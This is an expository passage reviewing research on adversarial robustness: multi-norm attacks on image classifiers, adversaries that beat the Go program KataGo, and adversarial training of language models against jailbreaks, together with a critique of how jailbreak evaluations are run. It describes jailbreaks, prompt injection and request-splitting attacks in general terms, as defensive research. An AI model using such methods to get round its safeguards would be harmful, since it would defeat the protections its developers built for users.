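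Some conflict between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is for the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature of +1 or −1 and many weak features of mean size η. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the weak features, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong one. Inputs of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack then have exactly the same distribution as inputs of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, the same as random guessing.

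In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training caused a different problem by masking the network's gradient. A network trained on PGD-style attacks in three norms kept only about half its accuracy once they also used gradient-free attacks. Like Mądry and colleagues' network, it had learned brightness thresholds. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels over a threshold, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so the training attack never found those changes.

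An attacker can also mix types of change. Tramèr and Boneh combined a scaled-down rotation and shift with a scaled-down ℓ∞ change, and lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both types from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about three points, much as the theory for linear classifiers predicts.

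Robustness to attacks in several norms at once has improved slowly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports that its model, which sends each image to specialised sub-networks, classifies 18.23% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under attacks in all three norms, compared with 15.21% for MSD, a method from 2019. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%.

### Go programs attacked anew

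An earlier study trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games, although the adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It used a cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, fails to detect the danger, and loses the ring. The attack worked even though Go seems a favourable place to build a robust system, since the attacker can only make legal moves, winning is well defined, and a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

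*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to its training games. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary and a defender in turn. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolutions caused the weakness.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The adversaries could query the program's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the number of visits measures how much. It plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits, while the transformer needs about 32,768 to match top humans.

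| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Lures KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

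The attack in the first row took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% as much as training its defender, but it won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder without preventing them. The defender from the nine rounds beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but it lost to new versions of the cyclic attack that look almost the same to a person as the old ones.

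Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program trained by playing against itself does not learn about positions it would never create. Training on more varied attacks might fix this, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness measures a different kind of progress from ordinary performance, and KataGo is a clear example of this difference.

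### Adversarial training for language models

Many attacks on language models are jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are harder to search for than altered images because text is discrete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust those numbers, but the result usually matches no token, so the attacker has to try many real tokens instead. That search is often too slow to repeat at every training step.

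In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attack the embeddings without converting the result back into text, which reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. Their method, CAT, combines a loss on these attacks with a second loss, on ordinary text, that keeps the model useful. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary text. They report that the resulting robustness can carry over to attacks that use real text.

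*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the attack further inside the model. If f computes the internal activations from a prompt x and g computes the output from them, training minimises

L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is the desired answer and PGD chooses δ within an ℓ2 budget. In the targeted version, each prompt comes with a harmless and a harmful answer, so PGD can steer the model towards the harmful one while training teaches it the harmless one.

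In both methods, the training attack and the real attack search different sets. Many altered embeddings correspond to no text, while a rewritten prompt can lie far outside the embedding budget around the original. For images, PGD searches the same set in training and testing, so the match is much closer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why CAT can work despite this mismatch. For a simplified transformer, it proves a bound on the error under input attacks, and the bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. The paper also tests a modified version of CAT on six real models against six jailbreak attacks.

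Other recent work again includes some text attacks in training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT combines them with embedding attacks and improves on embedding attacks alone, with a similar running time. The same paper cites theoretical and experimental evidence from 2025 that training on adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt, protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows with the square of the training length.

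### Problems that are harder to define and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that such results are much harder to interpret than a score on CIFAR-10. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small enough change to the image causes a wrong label, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the prompt, because a model should refuse to produce harmful content whatever the prompt. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

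Automatic searches for attacks are also less reliable on language models than on images. Gradient attacks outperform people on images, so a well-run automatic test is informative there. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automatic methods do, so a defence that withstands every automatic attack may fail against a skilled person.

Even deciding whether an attack has worked is difficult. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still miss the same harmful outputs the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so evaluators must also measure usefulness. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a published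 result impossible to repeat.

Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This is their reply to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

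Their title claims more than this argument can support. If poor evaluations make progress impossible to measure, they can't show that there has been none. Progress is also harder to measure on some problems than on others. In prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, judging success can be as simple as checking whether the model sent an unauthorised email. Success is clearly defined in Go too, but that has not been enough to make Go systems robust.

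Lessons from the image benchmark do apply to these newer problems. KataGo's first defence stopped the original adversary completely, and the extent of its remaining weakness became clear only when researchers trained a new adversary against the defended program. Athalye and colleagues had shown the same thing with image defences in 2018. Rando and colleagues cite language-model defences whose first evaluations also overstated their robustness. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrow problems with stated limits, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. The 2025 result on suffixes has this form, because it specifies a length within which other researchers can try to break it.
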